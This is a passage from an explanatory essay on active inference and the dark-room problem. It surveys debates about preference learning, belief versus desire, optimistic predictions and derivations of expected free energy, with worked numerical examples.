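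An agent that plans with expected free energy can avoid this by keeping its forecasts separate from its preferences. It learns through A and B that sitting brings darkness, and does not change C. Ninety dark steps then make darkness predictable without making it attractive. But if the agent also updates C by counting what it observes, its preferences change quickly. Its original preferences, written as counts that add up to 10, include 6 for the outside and 1 for darkness. After six dark steps the count for darkness is 7, and the agent would rather sit than walk through a door it knows is open.

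So a defender of active inference has to say which priors experience may revise. If experience may revise all of them, an agent can come to prefer whatever conditions it has been stuck in.

### Agents that learned what to prefer

Simulated agents have done something close to this. In *Active inference: demystified and compared* (2021), Sajid, Ball and colleagues placed an agent on a frozen lake, a grid of nine squares with a Frisbee on one square and a hole in another. The agent could not leave the hole once it fell in. It began with no preferences and learned them by counting its own outcomes. In some runs it fell into the hole first, kept observing itself there and came to prefer it. When the agent was also learning about the lake, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole. In other runs it came across the Frisbee and learned to seek it.

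The researchers count the hole-seeking agent as a success because it maintains a consistent way of life. That judgement is easy to make when the hole is harmless. Unlike in the dark-room case, the agent also started with flat preferences, so experience created a preference for the hole without overcoming an earlier dislike.

*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to agents with neural networks. These agents first learned a model of their surroundings, which the researchers then held fixed so that only preferences could change. On a larger frozen lake that stayed the same, agents that learned preferences over hidden states kept to a small area, and their preference for it became increasingly certain. When the layout changed every 20 steps, they explored widely. When it changed at every step, they went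 back to satisfying fixed preferences and headed for one of two preferred places.

In a simulated room where the coloured floor tiles kept changing, the agents developed a strong preference for looking at the grey walls. Those that started next to a wall did not move. A changing environment therefore does not guarantee that an agent will keep exploring. Sajid and colleagues partly attribute the result to how fast the agents accumulated counts for grey walls. In further experiments, removing accumulated counts kept agents exploring. The researchers also warn that a designer who lets an agent choose its own preferences gives up control over it, and they advise against using the method for self-driving cars.

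An agent can also learn its preferences from the behaviour of experts, as in Shin, Kim and Hwang's *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021). This protects the agent from preferring whatever happens to it first, but it assumes that there are experts with suitable preferences and leaves open where the experts got them. Preference learning remains a small topic. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) compares ways of specifying preferences in a grid world and leaves learning them to future work.

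### Which priors stay put

Da Costa and colleagues reply that some preferences are innate and never change, such as people's preference for a body temperature of around 37 °C and certain levels of oxygen and glucose. In the model, these preferences have infinite precision, which is like starting with infinitely many counts, so experience cannot shift them. This deals with Sun and Firestone's point that hunger in the dark is predictable, because a fall in blood sugar still scores badly however well the agent predicts it.

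The reply assumes that staying in the room will eventually threaten one of the protected quantities. That is true of food and water, but brightness is not an obvious candidate for the list. A person with only these fixed preferences could get used to the dark, leave when hungry and come back after dinner. They would not find the room unbearable for its own sake, as people do. A modeller could add an innate preference for variety, but would then need evidence for it beyond the fact that people leave dark rooms. (Whether preferences that experience cannot change are simply desires by another name is a further dispute.)

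Behaviour alone may not reveal an animal's preferences. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) simulates agents that must keep their bodies within physiological limits. Giving more weight to bodily signals can lead to the same survival as changing the preferred outcomes, so a model that fits an animal's behaviour does not show which mechanism produced it. The learning rule does not include preferences, but changing them also changed the likelihoods that the agents learned, because preferences affect which outcomes an agent seeks and therefore what it can learn from. An agent that had come to like the dark would probably learn little about the world outside, much as the tumbling bacterium learned little about running.

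A defender could instead say that preferences change slowly. If the agent starts with counts of 100 for darkness and 900 for light, 90 dark steps lower the surprise of darkness only from 2.303 to 1.747 nats. It would take 9,000 dark steps to reach 0.094 nats. This reply works only if something gets the agent out of the room before then, because slow learning just postpones the change. Curiosity could get the agent out while it still has something to discover, but novelty shrinks as the counts grow and runs out in an unchanging room.

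Friston's answer is that the preferences come from evolution. Tschantz and colleagues allow that an organism may learn its preferences or acquire them over evolutionary time, though they build them into their simulations. Evolution solves the problem of growing used to the dark only if selection also limits how far experience can change an inherited preference. Experience can shift an inherited starting point of 1 dark to 9 lit as easily as any other, unless evolution also supplied large counts or prevented learning from changing the preference.

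## Can prediction replace desire? The dispute since 2018

A preference that no experience can change looks much like a desire. Everyday explanations of behaviour give beliefs and desires different roles. A person who drinks a glass of water wants to quench their thirst and believes that water will quench it, and neither state alone would explain the drinking. Philosophers call the view that motivation requires both states the Humean theory of motivation, after David Hume. They often distinguish the two by their direction of fit. If the world doesn't match a person's beliefs and desires, the beliefs should change to fit the world, while the desires give the person a reason to change the world. Many defenders of predictive processing hoped to replace both states with prediction, and since 2018 their critics have used the dark room mainly to argue that this cannot work.

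### Three problems under one name

Sims's *The Problems with Prediction* (2017) had already divided the dark-room problem into three questions. The first is which environment an agent seeks, if not an empty one. Friston had answered that surprise is relative to a model, but this keeps an agent out of the dark room only if its model favours somewhere else, so a defender has to say where and why. The second is whether an agent that minimises surprise would explore, play or take advantage of good luck. Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw had asked whether a wolf that suddenly found plenty of deer would eat only its usual amount, and whether a person who had always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket. The third, raised by Thornton, is whether a theory that lets agents have any model has empirical content; he worried that it has none.

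Sims argues that the available answers depend on how much the theory is supposed to explain.

| Scope of surprise minimisation | What gets the agent out of the room | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Some of what the brain does | Separate processes that seek reward | One principle no longer explains both perception and action |
| Everything the brain does | Predictions of a fed and watered body | The predictions must be innate and must resist contrary evidence |
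| All adaptive behaviour, including evolution | Predictions that evolution built into the body | The theory may be true by definition |

Few defenders choose the narrowest scope, because much of the theory's appeal to them is that it relies on a single principle. Those who want it to explain the whole brain can say that the lottery winner takes the money because a deeper prediction of having enough to live on outweighs the prediction of staying poor. Sims admits that such predictions look less like probabilities and more like utilities the deeper they lie.

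He also asks why innate predictions wouldn't change like any others when evidence contradicts them. He suggests that bodily processes outside the brain can act as priors. For example, some bacteria have a chemical clock that keeps a roughly 24-hour cycle without outside signals. If photosynthesis is producing a lot of phosphate during the clock's night phase, the phosphate resets the clock. Sims treats the clock's natural rhythm as a prior and the phosphate as a prediction error. He accepts that a principle broad enough to cover bacterial clocks may have no empirical content of its own, but thinks it could still guide research.

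### Predicting hunger without acting on it

Sun and Firestone took their point about predictable hunger from the philosopher Colin Klein. In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), Klein argues that predictive models cannot easily explain motivation, because predicting hunger, or even starving to death, is not the same as being moved to eat.

A defender can reply that a hungry person also predicts being fed. Klein answers that if predictive coding is supposed to be the actual mechanism of motivation, the existing proposals either fail to match how animals behave or need more computation than a brain could manage. The free energy principle might avoid this problem, but only as a highly idealised model, like a frictionless plane in physics, which is useful but false of any real object.

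A simple rule such as "when I am thirsty, I drink" illustrates the difficulty with the mechanism. A thirsty person who predicts drinking can remove the error either by drinking or by dropping the prediction. To explain why people drink, the theory has to assume that the prediction is very hard to revise. Yet people revise it when they learn that the water is contaminated, or when they are fasting or on hunger strike. Adding exceptions to the rule doesn't help much because, as Sun and Firestone point out, nobody is born knowing about religious fasts. With enough exceptions, the rule would only describe what people do without explaining it.

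Klein also argues that if people perceive the brain's best current prediction, and get food by predicting that they already have it, they should hallucinate the food. The agent in the earlier reaching example had a mild form of this problem, since it had to believe that its arm was already most of the way to the switch. Klein thinks an organism would do better to predict its actions, which would let it correctly perceive both the problem it faces and its progress.

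He also questions the claim that, because creatures that minimise surprise survive, evolution supplies the right predictions. An animal can exist without being well adapted. A change in the environment can make it sterile without killing it, and natural selection requires reproduction as well as survival. Reproduction and survival can even conflict, as when selection gives Pacific salmon a fatal tendency to swim upstream to spawn.

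In an unpublished note of June 2020, *Predictive Processing: Avoiding the elephant in the room*, Klein added an argument about speed. In standard predictive coding, only prediction errors travel up the hierarchy. Suppose you open your front door and see an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that the prediction was wrong, the higher levels have to keep guessing. Identifying one of 1,024 possible objects would take ten rounds even with ideal yes-or-no questions. The signal could instead carry the full difference between the prediction and the elephant, but that takes as much information as describing the elephant. Since the prediction also has to travel down, the brain would use twice the bandwidth for the same result. Conant and Ashby, whose theorem Friston cites in support of the free energy principle, called control by error a "primitive and demonstrably inferior" method.

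This argument applies to circuits that pass only errors forward. It has less force against discrete-state agents that choose policies by expected free energy, because they receive whole observations. Even in predictive coding, errors may usually be small and easy to send, and Klein accepts that such models work well for some tasks, such as vision, which Rao and Ballard modelled. But a brain that is usually efficient may still react too slowly to a lion.

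### False or trivially true

Sun and Firestone's 2020 article brought the dispute to more psychologists. They accept that Friston's reply works on its own terms, because an agent that predicts it will not stay in dark rooms has a reason to leave. But they compare this self-prediction to an argument the psychologist B. F. Skinner made in defence of behaviourism.

Skinner explained behaviour by reinforcement, meaning that people repeat what has been rewarded. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that people talk to themselves, make music in private and imitate the sounds of cars, although nobody rewards them. Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves, because they find these activities rewarding. Chomsky replied that this was either false, since talking to oneself may not be rewarding, or trivially true, since any behaviour could be called self-reinforcing.

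Sun and Firestone see the same choice for self-prediction. Perhaps people don't have predictions about how long they stay in rooms. Or, if theorists can always add the prediction they need, they can say that people dance because they predict that they won't stand still, and give to charity because they predict good deeds. Sun and Firestone also quote Allen and Friston's proposal that people seek company because the brain has a prior that brains don't like to be alone.

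As with the mouse that leaves a dark box, the comparison is weaker where a researcher can identify the prediction from something other than the behaviour, such as the animal's physiology. Explanations by desire can be just as empty, since "she gave to charity because she wanted to" explains very little. But people who use such explanations do not usually claim that desire explains everything in the mind.

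### Optimistic predictions

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied the same year, in *Controlled Optimism*, that an agent's predictions must be biased towards good outcomes. An animal still expects adequate glucose throughout a famine, and this expectation keeps it looking for food. They also cite placebos. A patient who confidently expects pain relief feels some, and the effect, which reaches the spinal cord, depends on how confident the patient is. But an agent that expects too much is soon disappointed and loses confidence in its later expectations.

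On this account, goals and beliefs are not essentially different. A prediction acts like a goal when it is precise enough to drive action and like a belief when it gives way to evidence. A child's expectation that she will be brilliant at mathematics may start as something like a goal, then become more like a belief if she finds that she is not very good at it and revises the expectation. The account deals with Klein's fasting example without an endless list of exceptions, because during a hunger strike an ideological expectation temporarily has a higher precision than the expectation of being fed.

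This account explains a hunger strike only if something other than the strike itself shows which expectation is more precise. Van de Cruys and colleagues list evolution, repetition, learning from parents and peers, and making faster progress than expected as sources of precision. In principle, a researcher could measure some of these beforehand. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), warn that the account must not rely on a person adjusting precision as they see fit, because that would explain the person's choices by assuming another agent inside them.

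High precision also has an unwanted effect on perception. Suppose an agent measures its hydration from 0 to 1, expects 1 and senses 0. If the expectation has a precision of 9 and the sensation a precision of 1, the best estimate is

(9 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.9

Active inference implies that a parched agent believes it is almost fully hydrated. When an arm reaches for something, the similar false belief about its position lasts a fraction of a second, but thirst can last for days, and very thirsty people do not feel nearly hydrated. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that precise predictions about limb position largely determine whether an agent acts or revises its expectations. The feeling of thirst could then stay accurate while the arm reaches for a glass. But the theory would then have to explain why thirst makes the brain predict reaching for a glass rather than some other movement, which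 the traditional account explains by desire.

### Models that need not be accurate

Optimistic predictions are inaccurate by design, and Baltieri and Buckley (2019) think they should be. In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, they studied the problem with a simulated agent and concluded that it arises mainly because researchers assume that agents should have accurate models of the world. They trace that assumption to cognitivism, the tradition that explains intelligent behaviour by computation on internal representations.

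Their diagnosis fits the agent that learned to expect darkness after 90 dark steps. As its model became more accurate, the agent lost its reason to leave. An agent whose model exists to guide action could keep expecting light and walk out. In simulations by Tschantz and colleagues, bacteria also found food fastest when they had learned less accurate but more useful models.

The two-door agent still needs an accurate estimate of how reliable draughts are, or it will walk into the wrong door. So at least some of the model must follow the evidence while some of it stays biased, and the claim that "agents don't need accurate models" leaves open which parts must be accurate.

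### The Homeostatic Room

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone answered both replies by imagining a Homeostatic Room, which has a drip that keeps the occupant's fluids in balance, a thermostat, and whatever else the body needs. If optimistic predictions concern only the state of the body, this room should be paradise, but Sun and Firestone doubt that you would stay in it.

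The two-door model makes the problem more precise. If the body's needs are met everywhere, an agent that cares only about its body has no preference among darkness, light, a bump and the outside. It would behave like the earlier agent with flat preferences, which explores until it knows which door is ajar and then has no reason to go out rather than stay. In a larger world with more to discover, curiosity might keep the agent exploring for years. But curiosity wouldn't explain why the agent went to see an old friend whose conversation it could predict.

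Sun and Firestone allow that a defender can extend the optimistic predictions to friends and hikes. But they object that people call a prediction optimistic when it matches what they want. A feast with friends would be an optimistic forecast for one person, and a day of solitary meditation would be one for an ascetic. Defining optimism by evolutionary success would not help, because the ascetic's way of life goes against many evolved drives. On their view, "optimistic" brings desires back into a theory meant to do without them.

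Defenders could avoid the circular definition by dropping the word and specifying each person's predictions from their upbringing and habits. But the friend-loving hiker would then need one prediction for each desire in the ordinary account. The theory would replace the word "desire" without shortening the list or explaining why these items are on it.

### Predictions that nobody wants to come true

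People often predict things they hope will not happen. In Sun and Firestone's example, someone going out for the evening expects to drink too much, so they take less cash and ask friends to keep an eye on them. If predictions drive people to fulfil them, this person should drink more. Their friends, having heard the prediction, should encourage the drinking to avoid prediction error of their own. Likewise, someone who predicts that a stock market will crash doesn't usually try to cause one, and someone who expects their party to lose doesn't campaign for the other side.

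Sun and Firestone consider two possible replies. Perhaps the drinker does not know their own real prediction, or perhaps the prediction is "I'll drink too much or find a way to avoid it". The first would require the drinker to be remarkably ignorant of their own mind. The second doesn't explain which half of the prediction the person acts on, and does little to explain the investor who expects a crash and does nothing about it.

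An agent that separates its forecasts from its preferences has a better answer. Suppose the drinker will drink too much with probability 0.9 if they take plenty of cash and 0.3 if they take little. One agent scores these outcomes by its usual forecast for an evening out, which gives drinking too much a probability of 0.9. Another scores them by a separate distribution of preferences, C, which gives it 0.1. For each choice, the table shows the average of −ln of the probability each agent uses for scoring, and lower is better.

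| What the agent uses to score outcomes | Plenty of cash | Little cash |
|---|---|---|
| Its forecast (heavy drinking 0.9, moderate drinking 0.1) | 0.325 | 1.643 |
| Its preferences (heavy drinking 0.1, moderate drinking 0.9) | 2.083 | 0.765 |

Both agents make the same bad forecast, but the first takes plenty of cash and makes it come true, while the second leaves the money at home. Adding the value of information from the full formula for G would not change either choice. The second agent also handles the stock market case easily, because it can expect a crash without preferring one.

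### Whether C is a desire

The solution to the pessimism problem uses one distribution for what the agent expects to happen and another for what it tries to bring about. Junker and colleagues argue that this concedes that belief and desire are distinct. They think the literature has treated two different theories as one. In what they call optimistic predictive processing, everything is a prediction, and precision determines which predictions drive action. In preference predictive processing, the agent ranks policies by expected free energy, using C as the standard.

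They illustrate the difference with an agent that still prefers red to blue after learning that everything in its world is blue. C guides the agent's choices and does not change when the agent's beliefs change, which is how philosophers expect a desire to behave.

In the theory's textbook, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston describe C differently. They write that a preference is a belief about what the agent will do and encounter, so the concept of belief replaces that of value. Junker and colleagues answer that calling a preference a "belief" in this technical sense doesn't settle its direction of fit, which depends on how the agent uses the preference.

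Their answer seems right for agents with a fixed C, and it also deals with most of Klein's examples. If the two-door agent learns that its water is contaminated, it can still prefer to be hydrated and change its forecast of what drinking this water will do. A person who fasts needs a further preference, for keeping the fast, that outweighs the preference for food. Neither case requires an unbreakable prediction that thirst leads to drinking.

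The case is less clear when agents learn their preferences, C, by counting their own observations, as in the work of Sajid and colleagues. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It chooses dishes at random, happens to eat spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it likes spaghetti and from then on orders only that. People usually know whether they like a dish after one bite, and they can tire of a favourite. If the same observations update C and the agent's forecasts in the same way, the two distributions will tend to converge, and the agent will no longer be able to expect one thing and want another. Junker and colleagues conclude that preferences need a separate learning process that isn't just Bayesian updating.

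They present the choice as one between parsimony and universality. A theory with only predictions is simpler but cannot explain all of action. Adding C lets the theory explain more, but makes it resemble reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory, which also separate probability from value. Some philosophers still prefer the simpler theory. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) starts from the idea that the brain gives some predictions priority over others. Such an account has to explain why the drinker gives the prediction of heavy drinking enough weight to leave the cash at home but does not try to make it come true.

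### How far ahead the agent looks

Seth and colleagues defended prediction in another way. An agent that wants to reduce its errors over a long period should accept more errors now in order to learn about the world. They argued that minimising expected free energy leads an agent to do this, and that the formula balances the immediate errors against the later benefit.

Sun and Firestone asked whether the period over which an agent minimises surprise is a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. The answer can change what the theory predicts. Suppose that leaving the dark room adds 1 nat of surprise a day for ten days, and that what the agent learns then saves 0.1 nats a day. Leaving reduces total surprise only after 110 days, so an agent that looks ahead 100 days should stay and one that looks ahead 120 days should leave. If a theorist may choose the period after seeing what the agent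 did, either result will confirm the theory. Published simulations avoid this problem by stating how many steps ahead the agent plans, but the modeller chooses that number.

Some activities seem to bring no long-run benefit. Sun and Firestone mention a terminally ill patient who takes a trip they have always dreamed of, and people who replay a favourite song or reread a poem they love. The philosopher Andy Clark accepted in a 2018 article on the pursuit of novelty that not everything that draws people out of dark rooms is exploration with a later use. This was two years before he signed the reply on optimism. Sun and Firestone quote him as calling the human drive for self-actualisation the most challenging form of the dark-room worry.

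The patient's trip is less of a problem for expected free energy than it first appears. The formula rewards an agent for expected information even on its last step, when it can never use what it learns, so an agent with one step left would still press the light switch. But this also weakens Seth and colleagues' argument, because information gained on the last step cannot reduce any later error. Either the agent values information for its own sake, or the formula is not purely a way of reducing long-run error.

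Replaying a song is harder to explain by curiosity, because there is little left to learn from it. A preference in C would explain it easily. Seth and colleagues say that their approach may not explain roller coasters and poetry in detail, and offer it as an account of things like eye movements and learning. Sun and Firestone, who study eye movements themselves, object that the dark room problem was meant to raise the question of why people do all the other things that make life worth living.

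### What calling it a framework achieves

Seth and colleagues also defend the free energy principle as a framework rather than a testable hypothesis. Friston went further in a 2018 interview that Sun and Firestone quote, calling it a category error to ask whether a framework is falsifiable. Most philosophers of science would agree that falsifiability is too simple a test. Sims compares the principle with natural selection, whose core is also nearly true by definition but is still part of an empirical theory.

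Sun and Firestone reply that reinforcement was not a falsifiable hypothesis either. But the claim that reinforcement explains everything about human behaviour could be false, and defenders of prediction have made the same kind of claim. Sun and Firestone add that Skinner at least had a reason to describe behaviour in terms of reinforcement, because he thought talk of inner mental states was unscientific. There are many unfalsifiable ways to redescribe the mind, so defenders of prediction should explain why theirs is a good one.

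If a framework isn't refuted when particular models built on it fail, it also gets little credit when one succeeds, since another model built on the same principle could have predicted the opposite. Klein, in a passage that Sims quotes, similarly argues that a tautology may give us grounds to believe that something is so but doesn't explain what caused it. The explanation of why someone leaves the dark room has to come from a particular model of that person.

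Van de Cruys and colleagues describe how a test might work. A researcher would first describe an organism's body and niche and work out what expectations it should start with. Everything the organism does must then follow from reducing prediction error over the long term. They don't carry out this test for any organism in their reply, and Sun and Firestone complain that neither group says what result would make it give up the theory.

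### The thermostat

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Steven Byrnes asks whether the framework is useful even if it is true. Byrnes, who trained as a physicist and works on the brain and AI safety, agrees that the cortex predicts its sensory input and learns from its mistakes, but he objects to the principle as a theory of everything the brain does.

Byrnes uses the example of an ordinary thermostat. One can say that it "predicts" a constant temperature and turns on the heater to make the prediction come true. He then asks what happens if the thermostat sticks, or if two thermostats control one heater. Suppose they are set to 18 °C and 21 °C. If both must call for heat, the heater runs only below 18 °C. If either can, it runs whenever the room is below 21 °C. This is easy to work out by thinking about switches. One has to work out what the combined system does before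 one can say what it "predicts", so describing it as predicting adds nothing.

Some mathematical truths in physics are useful because they keep turning up in practical problems. Byrnes mentions Noether's theorem, which derives a conserved quantity from each continuous symmetry of the laws of physics. A commenter objected that most of his complaints about the free energy principle applied equally to Hamiltonian mechanics, a general reformulation of classical mechanics. Byrnes answered that physicists can hardly avoid Hamiltonian mechanics, but he had never seen a concrete claim about the brain that was easier to understand through the free energy principle.

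*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) cites an experiment in which cultured neurons learned to play the video game Pong. It also argues that a thermostat is an easy case because engineers designed it, while a brain grows and may need a more general theory. It treats reinforcement learning as a special case of active inference. But a more general description can be less informative about any one system, and the thermostat example depends on how the parts are connected, which the general description leaves out.

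The reply's author also concedes some ground, preferring to treat active inference as a theory inspired by the free energy principle rather than derived from it. If that is right, active inference can be testable even though the principle is a tautology, but a successful test of active inference would not be evidence for the principle.

Byrnes also distinguishes explicit from implicit prediction. A system predicts explicitly if it produces a signal now that is meant to match a later one, as a weather computer does and a thermostat does not. The reply says he never defines these terms, but this is a workable definition. Byrnes adds that learning to predict and learning to act need different algorithms, because the outcome shows what a failed forecast should have been but doesn't show which other action would have succeeded when an action fails. The reply answers that researchers should also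 study the two processes together, because perception exists to guide action.

That is reasonable, but it does not make them one process. Agents that use expected free energy update their beliefs from observations, then score policies in a separate step. In the discussion below his post, Byrnes says that avoiding wishful thinking requires updating desires and beliefs differently, and he thinks the free energy literature mixes them together. His criticism applies to the theory that relies on optimistic predictions alone, but agents with a separate C already do much of what he recommends.

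### Godfrey-Smith and the light switch

In *Living on Earth* (2024), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that perception and action do more than reduce surprise, because the dark room has limited appeal and staying there is a biological dead end. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, the 2026 review of the theory's textbook by the psychologist Lars-Gunnar Lundh, answers that the objection obviously does not affect the free energy principle.

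Lundh repeats that surprise is relative to a model and quotes Friston's remark that the first thing we would do in a dark room is turn on the light, because it resolves uncertainty. This is a good answer for someone who has just walked in, but it doesn't explain why a person who knows every corner of the room would want the light on or would eventually leave. Lundh also answers that human models include a preference for light over darkness, which would work for both people.

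However, Lundh is not convinced that such preferences are really beliefs. He doubts that a bacterium believes anything about how likely its preferred states are, and argues that a prescription cannot be reduced to a description. If he is right, the person leaves the dark room partly because they value being somewhere else, which is close to Godfrey-Smith's view.

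## Whether expected free energy follows from free energy, 2020 to 2026

An agent that minimises expected free energy (G) may leave the dark room out of curiosity, as well as because it would rather be somewhere else. If the formula for G follows from the free energy principle, so does this curiosity, but if researchers chose the formula because it makes agents curious, they have described curiosity without explaining it.

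The usual argument for G has three steps:

1. An agent that persists minimises F in everything it does, including its choice of policies.
2. It must therefore expect to choose policies that will keep F low. An agent that expected otherwise would choose other policies, and so would not minimise F after all.
3. The agent doesn't know what it will observe, so it has to average over the observations it predicts under each policy. That average is G.

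Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, question the last step. Even if agents must expect to minimise F, free energy in the future can be written in more than one way, and they argue that G is not the most natural.

### The direct extension of F

Variational free energy compares what an agent believes after an observation with its generative model. To extend it, Millidge and colleagues keep the same terms, make them depend on the policy and average over predicted observations. They call the result the free energy of the future, or FEF:

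FEF(π) = Σₒ Σₛ q(o, s | π) × [ln q(s | o, π) − ln p(o, s)]

Expected free energy has almost the same form:

G(π) = Σₒ Σₛ q(o, s | π) × [ln q(s | π) − ln p(o, s)]

In both formulas, p(o, s) is a model biased towards what the agent wants. Only the first logarithm differs. FEF uses the agent's beliefs after the future observation, as F does, while G uses its forecast from before the observation. Subtracting one from the other gives

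FEF(π) − G(π) = Σₒ q(o | π) × KL(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))

which is the expected information gain. G is therefore the direct extension of F with the information gain taken away, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that epistemic value is "present by construction".

They also argue that FEF discourages exploration. Like F, it splits into accuracy and complexity, and its complexity term is the information gain with a positive sign. In perception, this term keeps an agent from moving its beliefs further than the evidence requires, but in planning it would make the agent pursue its goals while learning as little as possible.

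In the two-door room, the effect depends on what the model p(o, s) contains.

| Action | Information gain | FEF without preferences | FEF with preferences C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sit | 0 | 0 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| Press the switch | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.966 | 1.273 |
| Walk left or right | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2.211 | 1.518 |

If p(o, s) is the agent's forecast, FEF is the entropy of the predicted observations and, as before, the agent stays in the dark room. If the model includes the preferences C, a matching term in the accuracy cancels the information gain. FEF then equals the average of −ln C, and the agent chooses by preference alone. So "discourages" is too strong for an agent with C, but extending F into the future gives the agent no reason to seek information in either case.

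Just as F is an upper bound on surprise, FEF is an upper bound on expected surprise relative to C. G is a lower bound on that same quantity when inference is accurate, so an agent can lower G while its expected surprise rises. In the earlier variant of the room, where the agent slightly prefers darkness to a lit view, pressing the switch has a lower G than sitting but a higher expected surprise.

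### Matching what is predicted to what is wanted

Millidge and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps the information gain. They begin with the idea that an agent should act so that what it predicts matches what it wants. Their "free energy of the expected future" is the KL divergence between an unbiased model and a biased one:

FEEF(π) = Σₒ Σₛ q(o, s | π) × [ln q(o, s | π) − ln p(o, s)]

This formula contains the same information gain as G, with the same sign. Unlike G, it also reduces to F once an observation has arrived, so an agent could use it for both perception and planning. Millidge and colleagues therefore suggest one could argue that the free energy principle requires their formula.

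However, with preferences over observations, the new formula gives the same score to the real light and the lamp that shows a door at random. The formula equals G minus ambiguity, and G is risk plus ambiguity, so only risk is left, as in the 2013 formula. Millidge and colleagues describe removing ambiguity as a further incentive to explore, but here it encourages the agent to look at a random picture.

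They do not object to using G in practice, and they leave open which formula, if any, the principle requires. They also suspect that a full account of exploration would have to connect several time steps, so that an agent could value information for its later use.

### Two derivations from Friston's group

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, developed planning of that kind and gave two derivations of G in an appendix. One starts with a prior over policies that makes a policy less probable the more ambiguous its outcomes are. Combining this prior with a free energy over states and policies gives risk plus ambiguity, which is G. This derivation therefore assumes that the agent avoids ambiguity. Friston and colleagues ask what justifies such a prior, and say that the other derivation is probably more fundamental.

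That derivation concerns systems that reach a steady state, in which the distribution of final states no longer depends on where the system began. The policies of such a system follow a score of the form

risk + β × ambiguity

where β is zero or more. It compares how uncertain someone who knew the final state would be about the policy that led there with how uncertain they would be about the resulting observation. If β is 1, the score is G. If β is 0, only risk over states remains, and the agent has no reason to prefer the real light to the random lamp, because both leave the room in the same state.

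G therefore doesn't follow from reaching a steady state alone. Friston and colleagues argue that mice and people have a β above zero, because you can't tell from where they are how they got there. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that β is 1. The derivation also describes how such systems behave on average, which leaves open whether an animal calculates anything like information gain.

### Plans that respond to what the agent sees

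Earlier active inference agents scored fixed sequences of actions, so the two-door agent could consider "switch, then walk left" but not "switch, then walk to whichever door is ajar". Friston and colleagues call the second kind of planning sophisticated, a term from economics for having beliefs about beliefs. A sophisticated agent considers what it would believe after each possible observation and what it would then do.

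The score, G, is recursive. For each possible next action, the agent adds that action's risk and ambiguity to the G of the actions that would follow, averaged over those actions and the observations it might receive. The calculation resembles the Bellman equation of reinforcement learning, which values a state by its immediate reward plus the value of the states that follow. Here the agent values states of belief instead of states of the world.

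In the two-door room, pressing the switch scores 1.273. The agent then sees which door is ajar and can walk there, certain of getting outside, which scores 0.511 and brings the plan's total to 1.784. The fixed plan "switch, then walk left" scores 1.273 + 1.518 = 2.791, because it takes the agent to the shut door half the time. Even this total is too favourable to the fixed plan, because it counts the same information at both steps. Counting it only once would give 3.484.

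The next table assumes that the agent stays outside once it gets there, whatever it does next, and that after an observation it takes the best action available.

| Two-step plan | Score with information gain | Score on preferences alone |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, then walk to the door seen ajar | 1.784 | 2.477 |
| Walk left, then walk right | 2.029 | 2.722 |
| Switch, then walk left | 2.791 | 4.177 |
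| Sit twice | 4.605 | 4.605 |

An agent limited to fixed sequences would try one door and then the other, since this always gets it outside within two steps. An agent that can respond to what it sees would press the switch first, which avoids the risk of a bump.

Such planning soon requires a lot of computation, because the agent has to consider every action after every observation. Friston and colleagues' agent stops following a branch when the probability of the action or the outcome falls below 1/16. In a maze of 64 squares with five possible actions, there are about ten billion possible paths over four steps, but the agent usually evaluates only several hundred.

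They tested the method in the T-maze with a cue that was right 95% of the time. One rat planned two moves ahead and another only one. As in the 2017 simulation, both visited the cue until they had learned where the reward was. When the researchers made the cue's location mildly unpleasant, the rat that planned two moves ahead still went there. The other stayed in the centre and learned nothing, because it could not foresee that a mildly unpleasant move would lead to a reward on the next one.

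### Does information need a value of its own?

Conditional planning can give an agent a reason to seek information even if its score has no epistemic term. Scored on preferences alone, the two-door agent still presses the switch first, at 2.477 against 2.722 for walking first. The light is useful only because it shows which door is ajar, which lets the agent get outside without a bump.

The comparison is slightly confounded because this agent also prefers a lit view to darkness. The variant with preferences of 0.12 for each lit view and 0.14 for darkness removes that preference. In this variant, an agent that looks one step ahead and considers only its preferences would sit. One that looks two steps ahead would press the switch, because that plan scores lowest, at 2.631 against 2.722 for walking first and 3.932 for sitting twice. It accepts a slightly less preferred first step because of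 what the light allows it to do next.

The same is true in Friston and colleagues' T-maze, where a reward has a utility of 2 and a punishment −2. A rat that enters an arm at random has an expected utility of zero. If it follows the cue, it can expect 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8, or 0.8 after subtracting 1 for an unpleasant cue. A rat that cared only about reward should therefore visit the cue, provided it could plan to follow it. The published comparison included a rat that considered only reward, and it sometimes stayed in the centre. But that rat looked only one move ahead, so the experiment doesn't show what a reward-seeking rat would do with the better planner.

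Researchers in reinforcement learning already study agents that plan for reward while anticipating how their beliefs will change, an approach called Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning. Friston and colleagues say that their method reduces to this approach when the agent always takes its best action. The methods then differ only in what the agents optimise. Bayes-adaptive agents can have any reward function, while G also makes an agent seek information that its task doesn't require.

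That difference matters most when preferences give the agent no guidance. If all five observations in the two-door room have a preference of 0.2, every two-step plan scores 3.219 on preferences alone, and the agent has no more reason to explore than to sit. The epistemic term lowers the score to 2.526 for any plan that reveals which door is ajar. Friston and colleagues found the same contrast in their maze. They removed the rat's preference for any location and its knowledge of which squares gave a mild shock. When its score included curiosity about the squares, the rat visited nearly all 64 of them in 64 moves. Without that curiosity, the rat took one step, found the new square safe, returned to its starting point and sat there for the rest of the simulation.

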